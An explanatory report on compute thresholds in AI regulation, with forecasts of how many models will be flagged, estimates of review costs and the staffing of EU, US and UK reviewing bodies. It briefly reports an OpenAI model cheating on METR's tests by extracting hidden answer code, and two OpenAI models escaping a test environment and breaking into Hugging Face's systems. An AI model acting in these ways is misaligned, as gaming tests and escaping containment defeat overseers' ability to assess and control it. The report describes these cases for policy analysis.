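# Regulator capacity and discretion when compute thresholds only flag AI models for review

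## What does a compute threshold decide, and what does it leave to the regulator?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a law treats an AI model differently. Governments in the United States and the European Union began writing such thresholds into their rules in 2023 and 2024, because they wanted to watch the few models that might do harm on a large scale without burdening everyone who trains one. A threshold is a quick and inexpensive way to sort models, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a given model is or whether its developer has taken enough care. A public authority therefore usually examines each model above the threshold (a flagged model), judges the risk and the developer's precautions, and decides what action is required. This second-stage review needs staff, money, access to the model and legal authority, and a law can set a precise threshold while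 leaving all of these vague.

### Counting operations

Training a model means running a large body of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

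The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, draws its best-known line at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating where a training run will land:

C = N × L × H × U

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that peak they reach. At the guidelines' figure of 989 trillion operations per second, 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, a common training chip, running at half their peak would perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that a run of that size costs about $7 million, a large sum for a university but not for a large AI company. Their estimate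 assumes an optimistic rental price and excludes salaries and all compute outside the main run. They also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a record-setting run would be ordinary two or three years later.

### A verdict or a flag

A legislature can use a compute threshold to impose a fixed set of duties on every developer above it, without officials having to judge individual models. Alternatively, it can use the threshold only to select models for closer review. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues for the second approach, in which every model above the threshold undergoes tests for dangerous capabilities and regulators impose restrictions based only on the results.

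President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came close to that design, because crossing its compute threshold mostly triggered reporting requirements. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, and California's governor vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that also used compute to define the models it covered.

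The AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify developers who owe extra duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a class that covers the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply straight away, at least until the developer shows that the model doesn't belong in the class. The threshold doesn't determine how much testing is enough or how far a given risk must be reduced. The European Commission expects measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and someone has to judge whether the measures for a particular model meet that standard.

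### Why use such a crude measure?

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should flag models for review but should not by itself decide how they are regulated. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of how wrong its predictions are. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk, because misuse can do more damage and more people come to rely on the model. Each of these relationships is loose. Capabilities sometimes jump even though loss falls fairly smoothly, and risk depends on much besides the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

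Compute is useful as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines approximate it as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. The developer chooses both in advance. No one can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design.

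Because compute is inexpensive to measure and available early but imprecise, Heim and Koessler argue that it should trigger low-cost duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results, which cost more to obtain but reveal more, should then determine what the developer has to do about the risk. Crossing the threshold can also trigger some precautions, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Regulators elsewhere already use similar filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

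One objection to compute thresholds is that they err in both directions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that still accepts compute as a first filter, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes that Falcon 180B does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. This example is only suggestive, because Cohere develops models itself and parameter count isn't the same as training compute.

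It is harder to dismiss the problem that a fixed threshold catches less as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes a sixteenth of that after three years, about 6 × 10^23, so a model that has it falls far below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds four techniques, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting frontier capabilities while staying under the threshold. One is to let a model compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training compute.

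These errors don't do equal harm. A large harmless model wastes reviewers' time, especially if many models cross the threshold, but the review can correct the mistake. A small dangerous model never reaches the reviewers, however good they are. Transformer responds that the alternative, testing every new model directly, would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. That seems right, but it only justifies having some filter, not relying on compute alone. Researchers have not agreed on what the filter should be. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests studying thresholds that combine compute with test results, and Heim and Koessler also expect combinations to matter more as compute becomes a worse guide.

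### The judgements that remain

Even when the compute threshold works as a filter and flags a model for review, the reviewer still has to make four judgements that the operation count does not settle.

1. Does the model belong in the regulated class at all? The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the usual sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Yet a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech stays outside, because it does one narrow thing. Someone has to say how narrow is narrow enough.
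2. Is the developer's risk assessment adequate? The reviewer reads the developer's account of what could go wrong, and looks for risks it left out and for conclusions that the evidence doesn't carry.
3. Is further testing needed? The developer's results may leave a gap, and the reviewer must decide whether the gap matters enough to hold things up.
4. Must anything be changed, delayed or withdrawn? The answer can be nothing, or an extra safeguard, or taking the model off the market.

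Much of the evidence for all four comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a set of computer systems to break into and count the successes, or ask for help with a biological weapon in a hundred disguised ways and see whether the model keeps refusing. Scoring such a test is easier than interpreting it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out, and the reviewer has to decide which. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want thorough evaluations to include fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and other enhancements, which by the estimates they cite can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

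In the EU, the UK and the US, this work falls largely to three public bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that.

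Technical compliance dialogues with developers are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and the Office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, and that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties.

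### One model under Articles 51 and 52

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and offer it in the EU. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it unless the developer shows otherwise.

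Developers have to use judgement when they estimate a model's training compute. The European Commission wants the total to cover everything that adds to the model's capabilities: the main run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Failed experiments don't count. In distillation, where a new model learns from an older one, the compute used to train the older model doesn't count either, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names distillation as a way to reach comparable capabilities while staying under a threshold. The estimate may be off by 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Near the threshold, whether a model is flagged therefore depends partly on how the developer counts.

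There is no such doubt at 2.3 × 10^25. *Article 52* of the same consolidated text gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Since companies allocate their chips well ahead, the two weeks will often begin before the main training run does. In the notice, the developer states the estimated compute to two significant figures and how it arrived at the estimate.

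When it notifies the European Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk. Arguments about capabilities must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, and the developer's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it gives reasons and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. If it accepts them, the extra duties end on the day the developer is told of the decision, and the developer must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

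The phrase "most advanced" is difficult to apply. The European Commission says that it does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities and that it expects the level to change over time. The 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, which Article 51 tells it to do "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. If the largest training runs keep growing in the meantime, a model at 2.3 × 10^25 can be well above the threshold but so far behind the leaders that it arguably doesn't meet the definition. Officials will look at how far the model exceeds the threshold and at its benchmark scores, but no particular score marks the boundary, so the law leaves them discretion to decide the case on their own judgement.

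The Commission has more discretion over models below the threshold. Under *Article 52* it may designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that the Act sets up. It uses criteria listed in an annex to the Act. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a copy of the list from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A developer below the threshold will normally have sent no notice, so officials or the panel have to find the model themselves. Because the Act uses the word "may", the Commission can also review a model and decide not to designate it.

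## How much review work does a compute threshold create?

Reviewers must judge every flagged model, so their workload depends first on how many models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's executive order, the forecast is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. At the end of 2024, about two dozen models had passed 10^25 FLOP.

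### Making and checking the forecast

Kumar and Manning start by projecting the total compute that the industry will use for AI. One estimate puts its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggest 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assume that 40 per cent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

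They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They let the largest run's share of the compute vary between roughly 5 and 50 per cent. This share matters a great deal, because a small one leaves room for many other developers near the top. A simulation fills each size group with models until the group's compute runs out. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals across 1,000 such simulations.

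| Median forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Total above 10^27 FLOP by year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, their intervals contained every observed count, but this is limited support because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, provides a better test. It has identified 33 models above 10^25 in a list that runs to mid-2025. The forecast median rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, so 33 is close to what the forecast implies for mid-2025. The list ends too early to be a test of the forecast of 77 for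 the end of 2026.

The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer reveals little, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gets a similar result with a different method, based on investment in the largest training cluster. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario has 10 models and its aggressive scenario has 80. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both projections use the same Epoch database of notable models.

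Neither projection is a forecast of legal caseload. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU won't regulate a model offered only in China, so their number may be too high for the AI Act. It may also be too low, since a company that modifies someone else's model can take on duties of its own. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a regulator might well want to review both.

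### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A law could instead flag any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, such a threshold would flag 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals that run from 6 to 35. The number stays flat because it depends on how developers divide compute among models, and hardly at all on total compute.

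For example, suppose the largest training run uses 20 per cent of a year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, together use 90 per cent. If the average model in that group uses 30 per cent as much compute as the largest, it uses 6 per cent of the year's total, so the group contains 15 models (90 ÷ 6). If total compute quadruples and the shares stay the same, the group still contains 15.

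These shares might change. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 models a year this close to the largest training run by 2030. The number falls to 3 if only one or two developers can afford to keep up, and rises to 56 if investment spreads widely.

Worse, a moving threshold lets models escape review without becoming any safer. Once the largest run passes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model trained with just under 2 × 10^25 goes unflagged, even if it can do everything that worried reviewers about a model of the same size a year earlier. Kumar and Manning leave the choice of threshold open, saying it depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

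### What one review costs

Published accounts usually give how many days testers had a model, which is a poor guide to how much work they did. The Substack writer miclchen collected these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help, and spot-checked the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks on GPT-5. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, had a one-week window for each.

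These periods seem to reflect release schedules more than any view of how long a review should take. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks, which is longer than most of the periods on miclchen's list.

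Figures for staff time are rarer. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That work covered only part of one developer's safeguards and did not assess risks from biological weapons or hacking.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, is at the other end of the scale. The assessment window was four weeks, but METR also had to write a private report for each company, agree with the company on what to disclose, and then write the public version, which came out in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on capabilities alone included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks.

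The number of models that testing bodies evaluate each year gives another rough check. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*) and more than 30 systems over two years (UK AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*). That is about 15 a year, roughly half the 32 new models above 10^25 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, though one model can go through several. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 and two from 2026, when METR put much of its effort into broader risk assessments. None of these totals distinguish quick checks from in-depth ones.

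Computing is the cheaper part, at least per attempt. In one set of hacking tests, UK AISI allowed the model up to 50 million tokens per run. The most expensive run cost under $60 and the average about $10, so a thousand runs would cost around $10,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a 2026 article on Hugging Face, reports similarly low costs per run for less demanding tests. One project paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or just under $2 each. But the article also reports that running one frontier model through one benchmark once cost $2,829.

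Testing costs rise steeply with the difficulty of the task. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling adds five percentage points, adding twenty takes four doublings, or sixteen times the tokens. A reviewer who stops early to save money will underestimate the model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues against fixed budgets for this reason, and The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25 per cent when the institute allowed more compute. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which introduces a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

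People still have to work out what the results mean, and more compute may not help with that. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art.

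Public contracts show what it costs to build the tests. The AI Office's tender for outside technical help was worth €9,080,000 in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, describes three years of workshops, risk models and evaluation tools.

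The average lot is about €1.5 million, but dividing that by the number of models would not give the cost of a review, because much of the money buys methods that the AI Office can reuse. An agency has to pay for those methods whether five models cross the threshold or fifty, so a higher threshold saves only the cost of applying them to the models no longer flagged.

### After release

A reviewer who approves a model in March may have to look at it again in June because the developer has given it new tools or released an updated version, or because other companies have built agents on top of it. Its abilities can also change without further training if users let it compute for longer on each answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using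 about 25 times as much compute when the model answers. The gain varies by task, and the best performance still takes a lot of both kinds of compute.

The UK government describes UK AISI's testing as continuous before and after deployment, and CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for tests after release. An update can be quicker to review than a new model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built on its earlier review of GPT-5, judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, and finished in two weeks instead of three.

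The AI Act also creates recurring work. The European Commission has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If it keeps a designation in place after a reassessment, the developer can request another reassessment after six months. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and someone will have to read the submissions.

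METR would rather review companies periodically than review each model at release, at least for the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The AI Office is considering something similar. In its *Call for participants* of November 2026, the European Commission invites proposals on "embedded" evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer over an extended period, and asks whether this should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic. The number of such reviews grows with the number of developers, which is much smaller than the number of models, but each review takes longer.

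### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an agency has 40 technical staff who work 44 weeks a year and spend 60 per cent of their time on reviews:

40 × 0.6 × 44 = 1,056 person-weeks a year

A review by six people over four weeks, the 20 business days in the EU's code, takes 24 person-weeks. At that rate, the agency can finish 44 reviews a year. If 60 models cross the threshold in a year, 16 will not be reviewed that year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, so 60 is on the high side, but their 95th-percentile count grows by 105 that year.

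The table below estimates how many models a higher threshold would flag, assuming that new models are spread across sizes as in the 2028 medians, where about 34 of the 48 exceed 10^26 and 17 exceed 10^27. It scales the counts up to a total of 60 models. The last three columns show how many reviews the agency would fail to finish at three depths of review.

| Threshold | Flagged models | 12 person-weeks each | 24 person-weeks each | 48 person-weeks each |
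|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 0 | 16 | 38 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 43 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Review depth affects the result more than the threshold does. If the agency halved the depth of its reviews, it could review all 60 models and 28 more. If it instead raised the threshold tenfold, it could review every model still flagged, with capacity for one more. An agency that doubled the depth of its reviews would have to raise the threshold a hundredfold to keep up. Depth is also more uncertain, since published accounts range from a few working days to several months.

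Raising a fixed threshold removes a smaller share of new models from review each year. By the median estimates for 2026, raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 cuts the number of new models above the threshold from 32 to 17, nearly half. By 2028, the same change cuts the number by less than a third, because a larger share of new models exceed both thresholds.

The agency could spend less time reviewing updates. Suppose 30 of the 60 models are new versions of models it has already reviewed, and each takes a third less work, in line with the time METR saved on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The total falls from 1,440 person-weeks to 1,200, still 144 more than the agency has. To finish every review, it would have to spend less than half the work of a full review on each update, and it would need a way to tell beforehand which updates are minor.

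This leaves out follow-up work on models already on the market, which depends a good deal on the height of the threshold. Follow-up work grows with the total number of flagged models still in use, while first reviews grow only with the number of new ones each year. If each of the 165 models above 10^25 in 2028 needed four person-weeks of follow-up a year, that would take 660 of the agency's 1,056 person-weeks and leave time for 16 new reviews. With the threshold at 10^26, there would be 81 models to follow and time for 30 new reviews. The actual workload would be lighter because developers withdraw old models, but a model whose weights anyone can download stays in use for as long as people want to run it.

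## How many people and how much money do the reviewing agencies have?

With 40 technical staff, the agency in the worked example could finish about 44 four-week reviews a year. The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models, has roughly 40 people, not all of them technical. UK AISI has about 90 technical staff but can't order a developer to do anything. CAISI has the smallest budget of the three, although most of the leading developers are American.

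| | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (US) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | Probably fewer than 85 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to model review | About 36 to 40 in the safety unit, 71 with the compliance unit (July 2026) | No separate count | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | £100 million at the start, roughly $80–90 million a year in 2026 |
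| Power over developers | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines | None of its own | None of its own |

### Counting the AI Office

Press reports give staff figures for the AI Office ranging from 36 to more than 140. Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things.

The EU AI Office as a whole had more than 140 staff in June 2026, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That was already the target in May 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, so reaching it took two years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff in September 2025 and a plan to recruit another 35 by the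 end of that year. If both counts are close to exact, the Office had a net gain of about 15 people in nine months, less than half of what it had planned to recruit in four. It may have hired more than 15 people if others left.

Those 140 people work in six units. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists two that deal with flagged models, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", and four others for robotics, innovation policy, health, and "AI for societal good". In the Office's first year, an opinion article in European Business Review complained that 80 extra staff had been promised in December 2023 to implement the AI Act, but the Office seemed to be spreading its people over other tasks.

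The two relevant units, one for safety and one for compliance, had 71 people between them in late July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The safety unit had 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though Virkkunen had said "over 40" a few weeks earlier. The New York Times counted about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Vacancies or temporary contracts might explain the difference, which is too small to matter much. The compliance unit must then have between 30 and 35 people.

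McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis described what are probably the same posts as about 40 contract positions that would open across the two units during 2027. If so, the new staff had not started when enforcement began in August 2026, and the two units would reach about 111 people only once the Commission had filled every post and replaced everyone who left.

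Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the AI Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. A Council of the EU working paper gives the same number of full-time posts for the mandate that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, adds to the Office's work. Under the Omnibus, the Office supervises finished AI products as well as models when one company makes both, and also AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The 53 posts are therefore mostly for work other than reviewing flagged models, such as checking whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine. It is unclear how far the 40 posts for 2027 overlap with these 53.

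The AI Office can also draw on the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had recently held its first meeting when enforcement started, and it advises national authorities as well as the Office. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel's alerts can also lead to an evaluation or a designation. The panel provides expertise that the Commission doesn't have to hire, but its members are advisers, and the same 71 staff have to handle every alert they send.

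### American and British money

The size of CAISI's budget depends on whether one counts a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million for 2026, counting $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave only the $10 million appropriation.

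This also explains why the two accounts seem to disagree about UK AISI's funding. Transformer put it at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News at about eight times. Six times Transformer's $15 million figure for CAISI is $90 million, and eight times ABC's $10 million figure is $80 million, so the two totals are fairly close.

Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If UK AISI still had about 250 staff, CAISI had fewer than 85, and perhaps far fewer. UK AISI's budget is between $320,000 and $360,000 per employee. That covers computing and everything else the institute buys as well as salaries, so it roughly indicates what each additional employee would cost a body of this kind.

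The nearest equivalent for the AI Office is a starting budget of €46.5 million, a figure Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. UK AISI started with £100 million, more than twice as much. Neither sum is an annual budget, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's $10 million a year.

### The skills a review takes

Total headcount can hide a shortage of one kind of specialist, and a thorough review needs several kinds.

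Machine-learning engineers get the model running in the test environment, give it tools and fine-tune it where the developer allows it. Security specialists build the networks the model will try to break into and judge whether a successful attack there would also work against a defended target. Virkkunen replied that most of the staff she was describing had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Biologists and chemists have to read the model's answers about dangerous agents, because only someone who has done laboratory work can tell a textbook summary from the missing step that would help an attacker.

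Lawyers turn the findings into a decision that can survive a court challenge. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph calculates would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer facing such a fine would have good reason to contest any procedural error. The Office also employs policy specialists, economists and administrators.

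Reviewers also need secure computing and people to run it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment run by the company. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government body that tests models for the same hacking skills needs a test environment at least as well isolated as OpenAI's was.

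One kind of specialist can't easily stand in for another, so the scarcest kind limits how many reviews an agency can do. If each review takes four weeks of a biologist's time, and a biologist can spend about 26 weeks a year on reviews, one biologist can cover six or seven models a year. The agency would then need eight biologists to review the roughly 48 new models in the median forecast for 2028, however many engineers it had.

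### Why hiring in Brussels is slow

The most common explanation is pay. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to improve an offer.

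Pay can't fully explain the Commission's difficulty hiring, though. UK AISI pays more than a typical civil service post, but it can't match the companies either, since its total spending is about $340,000 per employee. It still grew to 250 people in under two years. The Commission's other rules probably hinder hiring as much as its pay does.

One obstacle is the hiring procedure, which takes several months. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, said that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. His institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation and donates to the publisher of Transformer, so he isn't neutral, but the dates support his account. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps the Office evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. The Commission announced in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half later, that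 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. In September 2025 the safety unit still had no head.

The Commission can also hire only EU citizens, which rules out most American, British, Indian and Chinese researchers. Pressure to balance the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further, though Baneth doubted that any written rule requires such a balance and thought it more likely an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many of those people move to the United States or settle in London, Paris or Amsterdam rather than Brussels.

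The Office has still made some strong appointments. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired people from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

### What the UK did differently

The British government set up its institute in 2023 to be exempt from much of the usual civil service procedure. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the aim was to work like a start-up inside government. The institute can pay above normal civil service rates, and for many technical posts it can hire people of nearly any nationality. Its senior staff include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, who also advises the prime minister on AI.

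UK AISI's money and freedom seem to have helped it get results. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documentation they published for their leading 2026 models, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the skill of CAISI's staff, whom Transformer describes as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. The administration had also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

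The AI Office couldn't just copy the British arrangement, because it has well over 100 responsibilities and must treat companies according to rules that a court will enforce, whereas UK AISI can choose what to work on and has no legal decisions to defend. Uuk acknowledged part of this when he said that many of the British staff may work only on advanced models. A fairer comparison is between the institute's 90 technical staff and the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, a ratio of about two to one. But a regulator could also have the freedom to hire foreigners and make offers quickly, which has nothing to do with regulatory duties.

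The Council working paper says that the AI Office's new enforcement powers don't require turning it into a separate EU agency, and that the Office remains part of the Commission, which already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself. The Office therefore remains subject to the Commission's procedures, including its citizenship rule.

### How many people would be enough?

Two estimates come up repeatedly in the debate over the AI Office.

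Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff between them. He is a party colleague and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so he isn't a reflexive critic. But his number is a legislator's judgement of what the job would need, made 20 months before enforcement began. In July 2026 the two units had 71 people, a little over a third of that number, and the posts planned for 2027 would bring them to just over half.

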